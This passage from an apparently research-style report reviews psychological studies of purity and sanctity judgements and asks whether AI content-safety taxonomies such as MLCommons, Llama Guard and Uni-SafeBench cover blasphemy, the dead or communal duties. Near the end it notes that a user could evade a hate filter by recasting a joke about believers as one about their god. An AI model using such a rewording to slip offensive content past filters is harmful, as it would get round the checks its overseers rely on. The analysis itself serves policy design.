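Jensen's interviews separate religious differences from national ones better than the survey does. She talked to 80 adults in India and the United States, some religiously liberal and some conservative, about moral questions such as divorce and whether a terminally ill person may commit suicide. In both countries conservatives appealed more to divinity and liberals more to autonomy. On suicide, a conservative Hindu and a conservative American both argued that God gives life and only God may take it, while liberals in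 both countries spoke of unbearable pain.

Religious conservatives in India and the United States differed little from each other, and the same was true of religious liberals. Conservatives and liberals appealed to community about equally often. Both groups thus seem to share a concern for family, duty and society, and they differ in whether they also appeal to God.

In a later study, Jensen interviewed 120 American Presbyterians, half from evangelical churches and half from more liberal mainline churches. The preliminary figures are the average number of times a person used each ethic per issue.

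| Group | Autonomy | Community | Divinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evangelical children | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Evangelical adolescents | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Evangelical adults | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Mainline children | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Mainline adolescents | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Mainline adults | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Children in both churches used autonomy first and began to use community as they grew older, but only the evangelicals began to use divinity. Jensen suggests that children find it hard to reason morally from an abstract, all-powerful God until adolescence. She expects divinity to appear earlier where worship is concrete, as in Hindu homes where the family bathes, dresses and feeds its gods, but has less evidence for this. The Presbyterians at each age were different people, so the table can't show that any individual changed.

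The children in Brazil and Philadelphia condemned the offensive stories more often than adults did, but they mentioned divinity in only 5% of their reasons. These results need not contradict her, since children may firmly condemn an act as against the rules well before they can say what it defiles.

### How often purity comes up

None of these studies recorded what people thought or talked about on an ordinary day, which would require diaries or repeated prompts. The reasons people gave in interviews are indirect evidence, but they suggest that people seldom bring up purity unprompted. Haidt and colleagues counted any mention of disgust, beastliness, human dignity, natural order or sin as divinity, but only 12% of adults' reasons qualified, compared with 31% for autonomy and 24% for community. Divinity was the most common type of reason for only one story, the one about the man and his chicken.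 Most people rarely encounter anything like that, so such reasons are probably even less common in daily life.

Some groups appeal to divinity often. Jensen's evangelical adults did so more than once per issue, even on ordinary subjects such as divorce and giving money to a beggar. A concern that seldom comes up can still be strong. When poorer adults heard about the man and his chicken, 87% in each of the three cities said the act was wrong everywhere.

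### What a national average hides

Researchers who use the questionnaire also warn against treating a country as one culture. UK Values' *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* calls "country as culture" an oversimplification and urges researchers to study differences within nations. These include disagreements between people who follow the same rules. Wainryb (2005), in *Moral Development in Culture*, argues that cultural psychologists tend to listen to people with the power to speak for a culture and overlook those who resent its rules.

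Her evidence includes studies of the Druze in Israel, a religious community in which men hold authority over the family. Both sexes said that a wife or daughter should give way when a man objected to her choices. But women and girls also said that if she refused, the man might divorce her, throw her out or hurt her. Many judged the restrictions on them unfair, so obedience in such a community is poor evidence of agreement.

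The same doubt applies to Bhubaneswar, where low-caste families told Shweder's team that the town's practices were universal obligations. They may have meant it, but Wainryb also cites fieldwork in India and Bangladesh in which women and people of lower castes defied traditions that restricted their work. The rule against eating fish applies to widows, and one who privately thinks it cruel has good reason not to tell a visiting researcher.

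An average also doesn't show how many people hold a concern strongly. South Africa's average purity score is 3.40, which suggests mild concern. If scores there roughly follow a bell curve, about a quarter of South Africans score above 4, and about one in six score below 2.5, which is close to the average for people with no religion. On the same assumption, about 7% of New Zealanders would score above 4, although their country's average of 2.58 suggests indifference.

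## Is impurity a wrong of its own or a kind of perceived harm?

Two people can give the same answers in a purity survey for different reasons. Suppose two believers both condemn the picture of the saint in sewage. One thinks it harms someone, perhaps the saint in heaven or a community whose morals will decline once nothing is sacred. The other thinks it harms no one but is still wrong. Psychologists disagree about which view is typical, and some doubt that anyone really holds the second.

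If impurity is a kind of perceived harm, a harm-based taxonomy is the right approach but includes too few kinds of victim, and policy writers must decide whether to count the dead, a god or a way of life. If impurity is a wrong of its own, adding victims won't be enough, and the taxonomy needs a new category. Some researchers hold instead that purity rules exist to protect self-control, which would mean policy writers should focus on a different set of outputs.

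### Stories written to be harmless

In a well-known interview, Haidt asked people why it is wrong for a brother and sister to have loving, consensual, safe sex. He had written the story so that nobody came to harm. As Gray and colleagues recount, when a participant said that the couple might have deformed children, the experimenter pointed out that the couple had used contraception. The experimenter dismissed every other reason in the same way until participants had none left, but they still condemned the sex.

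Haidt used the term "moral dumbfounding" for cases where people keep their verdict after losing every reason for it. He argued that in such cases the reasons probably never produced the verdict. On this view, people condemn the act by intuition and cite harm afterwards to justify it.

The argument works only if participants believed that the sex was harmless. Royzman and colleagues repeated the interview in 2015 and asked participants whether they believed that nothing bad would follow, and they tended not to. They may have reasoned as most people do about drunk driving, which seems wrong even when the driver gets home safely. Gray and colleagues add that a perception of harm can itself be an intuition, so someone may sense harm without being able to defend the feeling. Dumbfounding therefore shows that people can't always explain their verdicts, but it doesn't show that they see no harm.

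Moral foundations theory also links purity to its own emotion, disgust. According to the theory, our ancestors evolved an aversion to poisonous food and diseased corpses, and people later extended it to symbolic pollution, such as offences against God or the natural order. If that is right, feeling disgusted should make people judge impure acts more harshly, but affect their judgements of theft or assault less.

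The link with disgust is the weakest part of the case that impurity is a separate wrong. Researchers have tested it by exposing people to dirty desks, revolting videos and a spray that smells of flatulence. In some early experiments, this made people harsher about every kind of wrong, not only impurity. A meta-analysis that Gray and colleagues cite found a small average effect of 0.11 standard deviations, which fell to practically nothing (−0.01) after a correction for journals' preference for positive results. In another experiment, people listening to recordings of purity violations made more angry faces than disgusted ones, and also smiled more. People say that offences involving sex, food and God disgust them, but they say the same of a corrupt character.

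### A single drop or a teaspoonful

Better evidence comes from experiments on how people judge impurity once they have noticed it. Rottman and Young (2019), in *Dosage Distinguishes Impurity From Harm*, tested whether the amount of wrongdoing matters as much for impure acts as for harmful ones. They paired harmful acts with impure ones and varied the amount in the same way for both. In one pair, a person starves a goat or has intercourse with a goat, either "once" or "frequently". In another, a person kills two or fifty deer while hunting, or draws graffiti on two or fifty churches.

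American participants rated how wrong each act was from 0 to 100. The third study used very small quantities. For example, someone sprays either one particle or one fluid ounce of cow's blood onto a holy crucifix, and in the matching harm scenario, someone sprays the same amount of a hazardous chemical into a residential area.

| Study | Participants | Extra wrongness of the larger dose, harmful acts | Extra wrongness of the larger dose, impure acts |
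|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 177 | 14.6 points | 4.2 points |
| 2 | 81 | 12.0 points | 2.9 points |
| 3 (very small quantities) | 168 | 9.4 points | 4.4 points |

In all three studies, participants judged harmful acts considerably worse when the dose was larger, but impure acts only slightly worse. They rated the two groups of acts about equally wrong on average, so the weaker effect of dose on impure acts wasn't due to their seeing impurity as trivial. Rottman and Young explain the difference with the "mere-trace hypothesis," which holds that judgments of impurity depend on whether any contamination has occurred at all.

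Earlier experiments had shown that people also care less about intention when they judge impurity than when they judge harm. For example, they are less willing to excuse accidental incest than accidental injury. Rottman and Young considered whether this is because people pay more attention to outcomes when they judge impurity. Their results count against this explanation, since participants were also less sensitive to how much impurity an act involved than to how much harm it did.

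A defender of the harm view can reply that some damage is complete at once, as when a single blow shatters a vase. If a believer thinks the first particle of blood ruins the crucifix, the rest of the ounce adds little harm. Rottman and Young also concede that the difference may be one of degree, because the larger dose made impure acts seem somewhat worse in every study.

The impure acts were also stranger than the harmful ones, which complicates the comparison. Bullying a colleague, for example, is more familiar than masturbating with a chicken carcass. A single strange act may convince people that something is badly wrong with the person who did it, so they learn little more from repetition. Rottman and Young left strangeness unmatched because they regard it as part of what makes an act impure. They tested the explanation about character in a pilot study, where a larger dose affected judgements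 of character about equally for harm and impurity. This is only weak evidence against the explanation because the study was exploratory.

### Defiling oneself

If impurity were simply harm, it should matter most when one person does something to another. Dungan, Chakroff and Young (2017), in *The relevance of moral norms in distinct relational contexts*, studied things people do to themselves. They asked Americans to imagine standing with a friend in front of two buckets, one of painfully hot water and the other of a stranger's sterile urine. In the scenario, each person had to put a hand in one bucket for three seconds, and the participant chose who got which.

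Participants rated choosing the urine for themselves as more wrong than choosing the hot water (4.37 against 3.31 on a seven-point scale). When they chose for the friend, they rated the hot water as more wrong (4.08 against 3.58), but that difference was small enough to be due to chance. The design was also flawed because anyone who took the urine left the friend with the hot water, so participants may have been condemning the harm to the friend.

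The second study removed the flaw by having people judge twenty separate acts, such as breaking a leg or eating one's pet dog. People who imagined the acts happening to themselves rated the impure ones at 48.7 out of 100 for wrongness and the harmful ones at 29.8. When the acts affected a friend, the two ratings were close.

In the third study, Dungan and colleagues also asked about strangers. Participants again judged it worse to defile oneself than to harm oneself, but the result came mainly from those who imagined defiling themselves. A content policy mostly concerns what other people do, so the finding may apply only weakly. The saint picture is also an awkward fit for this research, because its maker defiles a sacred figure rather than himself or a friend. The third study included offences against sanctity, such as selling someone's soul to the devil, but the researchers averaged them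 with acts like smearing cat faeces on an arm.

### Nine meanings of one word

That averaging is common, and Gray and colleagues think it undermines the whole field. They searched a large psychology database for every paper from 1990 to 2019 that defined moral purity, found 158, and sorted the definitions into about nine meanings. They say other researchers might reasonably sort them differently.

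| Meaning of purity | Papers using it | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding pathogens | 129 | Eating rotten meat |
| Maintaining the natural order | 87 | Doing something "unnatural" |
| Chastity and avoiding sexual taboos | 124 | Incest |
| Avoiding what disgusts people | 137 | Doing something revolting that harms nobody |
| Self-control | 40 | Giving in to one's desires |
| Not being immoral in general | 37 | Any unethical deed that leaves a person feeling unclean |
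| Mental purity | 24 | Thinking immoral thoughts |
| Spiritual integrity | 79 | Signing a paper that sells one's soul |
| Respecting God | 81 | Treating something holy with contempt |

A typical paper combined three or four of these meanings, and 116 papers defined purity one way and measured it another. For example, a researcher might define purity as care for the soul and then ask about rotten food. The saint picture falls mainly under respect for God, a meaning that only about half the papers used, so many findings about "purity" may have little bearing on sacrilege.

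Gray and colleagues think purity has so many meanings because researchers define it by what it is not. About three-quarters of the definitions contrast it with harm, openly or by implication. They compare this to defining a group as everyone who is not a barber, which would include surgeons, toddlers and popes, who have little else in common. A theory about such a group is hard to refute because its defender can always switch to different members. For example, if disgust doesn't explain why people condemn blasphemy, a researcher can say the theory was about rotten meat instead.

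Loyalty and harm also cover many different acts, but Gray and colleagues cite evidence that Americans rated impure acts as less similar to one another than harmful or disloyal acts. The impure acts also fit the definition of impurity less well than the harmful and disloyal acts fit theirs.

Purity questionnaires also have a political slant, because they include more questions about chastity and God than about the environment. When researchers ask about pollution instead of sex, liberals express more concern about purity than conservatives do. Someone who would laugh at the saint picture might be appalled by an advertisement projected onto a mountain they hold sacred.

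Psychologists have compared judgements of eating pizza off a corpse with judgements of murder, which is both more familiar and more serious. According to Gray and colleagues, the apparent differences in how people think about harm and purity disappear when researchers control for strangeness and severity. Rottman and Young controlled only for severity, so strangeness could still explain their results.

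### Harm at one remove

Gray and colleagues reject a separate purity foundation and defend the theory of dyadic morality. It holds that people judge an act by comparing it with a mental template in which an intentional agent damages a vulnerable patient. The closer the match, the more immoral the act seems. Child abuse matches almost perfectly, and people everywhere condemn it, but they disagree about acts that match only loosely.

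In this theory, harm means harm as perceived by the person judging. Culture affects beliefs about who can be harmed and by what, so the theory can account for Shweder's Hindu families, who believed that a son's meal could endanger his father's soul. The theory thus develops Turiel's objection into a general account of moral judgement.

Gray and colleagues call most purity violations "higher-order harms", meaning acts that seem harmful only to people who already hold certain beliefs about the world. A small child understands why biting a sister is wrong, but has to learn a lot about religion before eating pork seems wrong. Gray and colleagues give the example of people who oppose gay marriage. They believe that it weakens the traditional family, that children then fail to learn right from wrong, and that the country slides into disorder. These opponents see real victims, though they seldom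 say that the wedding itself hurts a child.

In one series of experiments, participants read about supposedly harmless offences, such as someone rubbing faeces on a Bible, and afterwards rated a child as showing more suffering. Gray and colleagues conclude that people automatically see a victim when they read about sacrilege. But the child had nothing to do with the Bible, so participants may have condemned the act first and then seen suffering because they were upset. This would fit their theory, in which judging an act immoral also makes people perceive harm, but the experiment can't show that harm came first. The example also mixes sacrilege with dirt, which Gray and colleagues criticise other researchers for doing.

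The theory of dyadic morality is also hard to refute. If God, the soul, the family and the nation can all be victims, a defender can find a victim for almost any condemned act. Evidence that many people condemn an act while sincerely seeing no victim would count against the theory. Some of Haidt's respondents in Brazil and Philadelphia said they did this, but they may have sensed a harm they didn't report. To rule that out, researchers would need a measure of perceived harm that can show people perceive none even when they condemn the act.

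Gray and colleagues admit that calling every wrong a harm is like calling every creature in a zoo an animal. The label is accurate, but knowing only that a wrong is a harm isn't enough to decide how to handle it.

### What a correlation can show

Much of the support for the harm view comes from the high correlation between ratings of harm and impurity. When participants rated a mixed set of harmful and impure acts for both qualities, the ratings correlated at 0.89, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Gray and colleagues cite other correlations above 0.86 and conclude that harm and impurity hardly seem to be separate concepts.

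Two different things can also correlate highly because they share a cause. Height is not a kind of weight, but the two correlate strongly among children aged two to sixteen because both increase with age. Among ten-year-olds, the correlation is weaker. Condemnation could be the shared cause here, since a person who thinks an act is terrible may rate it high on harm, impurity and any other unpleasant quality the researcher asks about.

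General condemnation could make ratings of harm and impurity correlate strongly even if the two are distinct. Suppose each rating is the sum of general condemnation and a judgement specific to that question, and the two specific judgements are unrelated. If general condemnation accounts for 89% of the variation in each rating, the correlation between the ratings will be 0.89.

Two of Gray and colleagues' own findings fit this explanation. Participants rated the harmful acts as more impure than the impure ones, which would be odd if they took "impure" to mean defiled. In another study, ratings of impurity and immorality correlated at above 0.87. Gray and colleagues suggest that "impurity" may sometimes be another word for immorality. If so, the correlation of 0.89 shows that people see harm in what they condemn, but it is weak evidence about whether they can tell defilement from harm.

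When Rottman and Young had participants rate acts that were about equally wrong, the correlation between harm and impurity across sixteen pairs of high-dose and low-dose acts was 0.06 in the second study and 0.45 in the third. These low figures aren't decisive either, because there were only sixteen pairs and the researchers had chosen half the acts for being harmful and half for being impure, which pushes the correlation down. But participants could clearly tell the two qualities apart. In the second study, the impure acts scored 70 out of 100 for impurity and 55 for harm, while the harmful acts scored 51 for impurity and 68 for harm. The score of 55 also means that participants saw a good deal of harm in acts chosen for their impurity.

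Dungan and colleagues' third study comes closer to a real test because it measured whether impurity predicts condemnation after accounting for harm. With the harm rating held constant, each extra point of impurity went with about 0.28 more points of wrongness when one person acted on another, and about 0.58 more when people acted on themselves. Each extra point of harm went with about 0.5 more points of wrongness in both situations. If the two ratings measured exactly the same thing, the impurity rating should not have helped predict wrongness once harm was accounted for.

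However, their definitions don't rule out the harm view. They told participants that "harmful" meant causing pain and suffering, and that "impure" meant gross and unnatural. A person who thinks an act damages the soul or the social order might well rate it low on pain and high on unnaturalness. The impurity rating could then be measuring that perceived damage. Researchers could check this by asking separately about pain, damage to the soul, damage to society and defilement, and then testing whether defilement still predicts condemnation.

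Purity is probably not a single mental mechanism with its own emotion, but the present evidence doesn't show that every purity concern is a belief about harm. People treat at least some defiling acts differently from harmful ones. The main uncertainty is whether they would still do so if both kinds of act were equally strange.

### Purity as training in self-control

Léo Fitouchi, Jean-Baptiste André and Nicolas Baumard explain many purity rules without assuming a separate purity foundation or an immediate victim. In this argument, according to the summary in *Purity is still a problem* (DiMaggio, Gray and Kachanoff, 2023), people believe that indulging in bodily pleasures weakens self-control, which they think people need to work in a team, return favours and respect other people's property. They therefore condemn indulgence as a threat to cooperation, even when a particular act hurts nobody.

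This would explain why some societies have frowned on pleasures that seem innocent to outsiders. *Quantifying and explaining the rise of fiction* (2025) gives the examples of Neo-Confucian China and Victorian England, where people often disapproved even of sex within marriage, and suggests that moralists condemned made-up stories for the same reason. A survey of Americans in *The immorality of too much money* (2025) offers some indirect support. People who cared more about purity were more likely to condemn many kinds of excess, including excessive happiness. But they also condemned excessive competence, which doesn't suggest a lack of self-control, so they may simply value moderation.

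DiMaggio and colleagues accept that the account ties together some of the nine meanings but say it leaves out others. Nobody thinks that a son who eats chicken after his father's death, or a person who rolls in urine, is less likely to repay a loan. DiMaggio and colleagues would treat self-control as one way people come to perceive harm. They compare it to overfishing, where one person's catch does no damage but the sea would empty if everyone fished without limit. A puritan may likewise think that one person's indulgence is harmless but that the weakest would suffer in a society where nobody showed restraint.

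The self-control account is still useful because it is more specific. It predicts that people will condemn drunkenness, gluttony and casual sex, whereas the theory of dyadic morality cannot predict much about such acts without information about a culture's beliefs. The self-control account also fits the MFQ-2's statements about chastity, virginity and foul language, so a high purity score may partly reflect how much a country values restraint. The account explains little about reactions to the picture of the saint in sewage, which satisfies no obvious appetite.

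### What each theory asks of a policy writer

A policy writer who accepts the harm view would start by asking objectors whom or what an output damages. Objectors to the saint picture might name the saint, God, the viewer's soul or the unity of the congregation. The writer could then add some of these to the victims the taxonomy already recognises, but would have to decide which to leave out. If every perceived higher-order harm counted, a filter would have to flag wedding photographs of two men, because some people sincerely believe that such weddings damage society. The theory can explain why people see a victim, but a developer can't use it to decide whether to protect that victim.

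A policy writer who thinks impurity is a distinct wrong would create a category that requires no victim. The experiments suggest that such a category should work differently from one for violence. Many policies grade content by severity, but people who object to desecration may care little whether a user makes one picture or fifty. They may also care little about good intentions, as with the Sikh objections to Dhruv Rathee's respectful animation. Exempting small amounts or innocent motives could be sensible for other reasons, but it probably wouldn't satisfy these objectors.

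Someone who holds the self-control account would focus on how people use a system over time. They might worry about a chatbot that supplies erotic stories every night for a year, even if no single story breaks a rule. A filter that scores one output at a time can't detect that pattern. A policy writer would need some other basis for rules about sacrilege.

None of these theories supports a single category called "impure content". If a developer asked raters to apply such a category, one might flag swearing, another a picture of rotting meat, and a third a racist cartoon, because to that rater "impure" means "immoral". A filter trained on their labels would learn a mixture of the nine meanings, and nobody could tell from its score which one had triggered it. Gray and colleagues advise psychologists to study one clearly defined concern at a time, which is also good advice for anyone who writes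 labels for raters.

People who believe in a distinct purity morality have the same reason to be specific. Rottman and Young's examples of impure acts include using heroin, having sex with a sibling and painting graffiti on churches. Even if people judge all three by the same mental process, a developer would want to answer a heroin user very differently from someone asking for a picture of a vandalised church. The self-control account covers only some of what people call impure, so a category based on it would need a name that doesn't imply it covers the rest.

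A catch-all category would also let in judgements that no developer should want to enforce. Rottman and Young point out that their mere-trace hypothesis resembles the American "one-drop rule", under which one distant African ancestor destroyed a person's "racial purity". They see the same pattern in the belief that having sex once permanently destroys a person's sexual purity. A rater who held either belief could apply the label "impure content" to a photograph of a mixed-race family or an unmarried mother and still be following the label's wording.

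## Do AI safety taxonomies have a category for the sacred?

Most AI safety taxonomies have no category for the sacred. A collection of 174 categories from 17 frameworks includes none for blasphemy or mockery of the dead, though a developer could write narrow categories for these without accepting a catch-all such as "impure content". Religion appears in two lists outside that collection, and Chinese rules protect something close to Shweder's ethic of community. Many taxonomies also restrict sexual content, and some restrict swearing. Psychologists include both in their measures of purity.

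### A count of 174 categories

The 174 categories come from an appendix by Egal and Taskin, who cover nine deployed safety systems and eight frameworks for research or child safety. They did not devise the counting rule used below or produce the results.

A category counts if its definition says the rule protects, or exists because of, a sacred object or place, a religious offence such as blasphemy, the dead, or a duty to family or community. Definitions that protect people because of their religion don't count, since a rule against abusing Hindus doesn't protect a Hindu god. Definitions that mention death only as graphic content don't count either. The count is based on the definition's wording for 145 categories and on the name alone for the other 29, in 26 cases because the framework has published no definition.

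| What the rule protects | Categories | Nearest wording |
|---|---|---|
| A sacred object or place | 0 | Azure's violence category covers language about damaging things as well as people |
| Religion, against offences such as blasphemy | 0 | Three definitions mention "profane" language, meaning swearing |
| The dead | 0 | Llama Guard's defamation category covers only living people |
| A duty to family or community | 1 | KORA's category on authority covers content that turns a child against parents, caregivers or educators |

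Even the single entry depends on a generous reading. KORA is a child-safety benchmark, and it may include children's trust in their parents because parents keep them safe, not because children owe them respect. On a stricter reading, every row would be zero. YAIR, another youth framework, has a category for AI's disruptive influence on young people's "behavioral norms" that might count on a looser reading, though the definition doesn't specify any norm.

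KORA's "Rigid Worldview Shaping", one of the categories counted by name, may well touch on religion. The name suggests a worry about making children closed-minded, which could be a reason to restrict religious teaching as easily as to protect it.

Some of these taxonomies overlap, so the zeros don't represent 17 independent decisions. Llama Guard 4 sorts harms by the MLCommons list, the public standard with 12 hazards, according to *SalamahBench*, a safety benchmark for Arabic language models (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026). WildGuard and Safe-Child-LLM also share several category names almost word for word.

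### What four large companies spell out

The appendix includes short category texts from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. None of them uses the word "religion".

| Text | Hate | Sexual content | Gore | The dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation filter | Hate based on race, gender, ethnicity and so on | Content meant to arouse | Death, violence or injury, with a separate category for graphic detail | Only as something depicted |
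| Anthropic's usage policy | Inciting violence or hateful behaviour | Sexually explicit content | No category | No category |
| Google's Gemini filters | Rude, disrespectful or profane content | Sexual acts or other lewd content | No category | No category |
| Meta's Llama Guard | Demeaning people for sensitive personal characteristics | Erotica | No category; violent crime counts only if a response enables, encourages or endorses it | Defamation of living people only |

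Google's Gemini definition of hate speech leaves the most room for a sanctity concern because it doesn't require a victim. Read literally, it covers a disrespectful picture of a god. But the hate category in ShieldGemma, Google's content filter, covers content that targets identity or protected attributes, so it would not flag the same picture. Because the Gemini category is called "hate speech", a rater with only that definition would have to guess whether "disrespectful" means disrespectful to people.

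These definitions are brief, and companies also write longer guidance for their models. A model may therefore have instructions about sacred figures that no filter category mentions.

### Company policies and Chinese rules

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) has a larger list, with 314 distinct risks drawn from those longer usage policies and from government rules. Researchers read 16 policies from nine AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta but not xAI, and eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China. They extracted the risks line by line, without help from a language model.

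The researchers discuss religion as a characteristic of people. They found 20 characteristics that policies protect from discrimination, including religion, beliefs and caste, and paired each one with every discriminatory activity to get 60 risks. That implies three activities, so religion, beliefs and caste account for nine of the 314 risks. All nine concern unfair treatment of a person. The researchers discuss most of the other risks in groups rather than one by one, so the full list could still include a rule about a sacred object.

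The companies do protect the memory of some of the dead. Twelve of the 13 sets of company policies included detailed rules against celebrating suffering. Mistral, a French developer, banned denial of major violent events such as the Holocaust, and Cohere, a Canadian one, banned belittling victims. Someone who generated a denial of the Holocaust and showed it to nobody would still break Mistral's terms, much as the maker of the saint picture offends believers without showing it to them. Mistral may want to stop such material from spreading, or it may regard the denial as wrong in itself. The rule covers victims of atrocities and would not help the family of someone who died of natural causes.

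Chinese policies add a concern for the community. Of the company policies and government regulations the researchers examined, only DeepSeek's, Baidu's and China's had rules against "disrupting social order", which covers subverting state authority and damaging state interests. In Shweder's terms, the state takes the place of the community, and citizens owe it loyalty and respect. The researchers say that regulators create censorship when they force companies to avoid some of these risks. If AI policy recognises duties to a community, governments are likely to claim that those duties are owed to them, as Turkey's prosecutor did for its president.

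China's generative AI rules also mention damage to "dignity, honor and reputation", wording the researchers did not find in EU or US regulations. Honour is very important in many moral codes, but a regulator could apply this rule only as an ordinary defamation law that protects living people.

Some of these policies have certainly changed since 2024, when developers were testing for less than the policies prohibited. The most extensive safety benchmark examined in *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) covered 71% of the 45 mid-level categories in the AIR 2024 list.

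### Two lists that name religion

Roblox, the online games platform, has a "Religious Content" category in its filter for language models, one of 25 listed in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025). Discrimination, slurs and hate speech have a separate category, so this one presumably covers something other than abuse of believers. It may restrict religion as a subject, as "Political Figures and Entities" seems to do with politics. If so, a prayer and a description of a desecrated shrine could get the same label, and the category would protect the platform from controversy more than it would protect anything sacred.

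Roblox has also published a test set for filters. Its staff tried to provoke bad responses from a language model, and a label counted only if two of three policy experts agreed on it. Of the 2,872 examples, 892 break a rule. None of those is labelled "Religious Content", while 13 are labelled "Spam" and two "Paid Random Items". A filter could therefore get a perfect score without recognising religious violations. The training data for Roblox's filter may have been broader, because Nandwana and colleagues had a language model write prompts from a policy document that included every category.

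*Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents Uni-SafeBench, a benchmark of 2,939 malicious requests for AI models that can both interpret and create images. One of its 16 categories, "Religion", covers religious extremism, cult propaganda, "blasphemy against orthodox religions" and the use of religion to incite hatred. The category excludes neutral theological discussion.

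Uni-SafeBench protects "orthodox" religions from blasphemy and treats cults as a danger, but its definition includes no test for telling them apart. Many religions began as movements that their neighbours considered cults. A new faith's sacred figures could therefore go unprotected, and its preaching could be flagged as propaganda.

The category also combines offences as different as recruiting for a violent sect, which can get people killed, and drawing a rude cartoon of a prophet, which offends those who revere him. In Peng and colleagues' one breakdown of results by category, responses to religion requests were safe in 20% of 20 tests that paired a harmless image with a harmful question, and in 67% of 30 image-generation tests. The breakdown doesn't separate blasphemy from extremism, so it can't show how readily a model produces blasphemy.

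The benchmark's AI judge may also fail to apply the exemption for theology. It assesses each response twice, once with a summary of the user's intent and once from the response alone. The instructions for the second assessment list "religion" and "politics" as unsafe subcategories and tell the judge to mark any response that belongs to one of them as unsafe, but they don't repeat the definition or the exemption. The judge still agreed with human reviewers about 94% of the time in these assessments. However, every request in the benchmark was malicious, so the agreement doesn't show how the judge would treat a neutral question about the Trinity.

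Uni-SafeBench also has a category for breaches of public order, which covers acts that violate "social morality, public order, or civilized norms" without being serious crimes. Its examples include littering, jumping queues and urinating in public. The category is closer to the ethic of community than anything in the Western companies' texts, although it concerns courtesy to strangers more than duty to parents or ancestors.

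### Arabic labels that did not fit

Local concerns can also disappear when researchers convert a dataset to a standard taxonomy. Abdelnasser and colleagues built SalamahBench by merging nine existing datasets. They mapped the original labels to the MLCommons categories and used "Others (harm)" or "Others (non-harm)" for labels that didn't fit.

| Original label | Source dataset | New label |
|---|---|---|
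| Religion | LinguaSafe | Hate |
| Insult | X-Safety | Hate |
| Profanity | LinguaSafe | Others (harm) |
| Ethics and Morality | X-Safety | Others (harm) |
| Cultural Preservation and Social Issues | Arabic safeguard dataset | Others (non-harm) |

The change to "Religion" may have lost little. LinguaSafe listed religion beside race, gender and age, which suggests the label already meant hatred of religious groups. The last row, on the Arabic safeguard dataset, matters more. Its makers adapted it from a Chinese dataset, replacing regionally sensitive material with Arab equivalents. Abdelnasser and colleagues classed its cultural and political topics as harmless unless they came with further harmful intent. SalamahBench collects harmful prompts, so this decision probably excluded most of the material under those labels.

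The researchers had a good reason not to keep every locally sensitive topic as a hazard. The same dataset had one label for human rights and freedom of expression and another for controversial historical events, so their benchmark would have rewarded models for refusing to discuss human rights. But with the MLCommons list, they could not keep a narrower concern, such as desecration, while dropping the rest.

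The researchers kept prompts under "Others (harm)" in the benchmark but reported them separately and left them out of the main average across categories, which covers only the 11 named hazards. By contrast, defamation was a named category with its own count, so the researchers could see that it had too few examples, and they added 100 new prompts.

Abdelnasser and colleagues write that Arabic speakers may refer to religion, honour and social norms indirectly, which makes harmful requests harder for filters to detect. Their benchmark is useful for measuring whether models recognise standard hazards in Arabic and its dialects, but it can't reveal hazards missing from the standard list.

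### Sex, swearing and gore

The taxonomies omit the sacred, but they contain rules that can be broken without a victim. Twelve of the 17 frameworks in Egal and Taskin's appendix have a category for sexual content in general, separate from abuse or crime. The MLCommons category covers explicit material "even when not directly associated with criminal activity". An erotic story about two consenting adults breaks this rule, although nobody in the story is harmed and the reader asked for it.

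A purity concern could explain a rule restricting erotica, since the MFQ-2 measures chastity as part of purity. But companies also have reason to keep erotica from children and from adults who didn't ask for it. Nandwana and colleagues argue that dating content may be acceptable in a product for adults and inappropriate in one for minors. Someone who thinks erotica degrades whoever reads it would object to it in either product, so a rule that depends on the reader's age is probably there to protect children.

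The MFQ-2 also has a statement about foul language, and four of the 17 frameworks restrict profanity itself. According to *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, only DeepSeek and Baidu specifically banned offensive language in their usage policies. Companies thus often filter for profanity without forbidding it in their terms, perhaps because they consider it a matter of taste for each customer to decide.

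Gore could raise a purity concern too, since many people find a mutilated corpse defiling as well as frightening. At least four frameworks cover violent images or descriptions even when nobody is encouraging violence, but the MLCommons standard has no gore category. OpenAI's rule against depicting violence had mentioned bodily distortion. The company dropped that rule from its 2024 usage policy, though its moderation filter still has two categories for depictions of violence. The filter might flag a picture of a saint's body torn apart, but only for the gore.

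Rules against hate protect believers but not the symbols they revere. Many defenders of free speech want the line there, because it lets people attack an idea as harshly as they like while protecting those who hold it. A believer whose identity is tied to a sacred figure may feel an insult to the figure as a personal insult, but that feeling alone doesn't make the insult a violation.

### Five outputs and one standard

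The MLCommons list is a good test case because many other systems borrow it. The table applies the list's categories, as Abdelnasser and colleagues define them, to five invented outputs. It shows how a filter would classify each output if it could read both text and images and followed the definitions exactly.

| Invented output | Caught? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A picture of a widely worshipped god lying drunk in a gutter | No | Hate requires hostility towards people with a protected attribute, and a god isn't one of them |
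| A comic story in which a man lines his dustbin with pages from a scripture | No | Non-violent crime includes property damage, but the man owns the book and the story gives no instructions for a crime |
| An imitation of a user's dead father that makes fun of his stammer | No | Defamation requires a false claim about a living person |
| Advice to a son that he can ignore his family's rule against cutting his hair while in mourning | No | Specialised advice covers regulated fields such as medicine, law and finance |
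| A joke that members of a named religion are filthy and should be kept out of shops | Yes | Hate, because it promotes discrimination against people for their religion |

The filter catches one of the five example outputs. The examples show what the definitions require, and four of them deliberately have no living target, so this result is not an estimate of how much offensive content gets through.

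Small changes to the examples would alter the result. If the man with the dustbin explained how to steal scriptures from a temple, the story would fall under non-violent crime. If the imitation revealed the father's medical history, the privacy category might apply, depending on whether privacy extends to the dead. In both cases, the filter would respond to the added detail rather than to what the believer or the family objected to.

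A user who wants to humiliate a religious group could rewrite a joke about its members as a joke about their god. The new version might hurt them more, but it would no longer meet the definition of hate. A rater who knows something about the group might recognise the intent and label it hate anyway, though the written rule neither requires nor clearly allows this.

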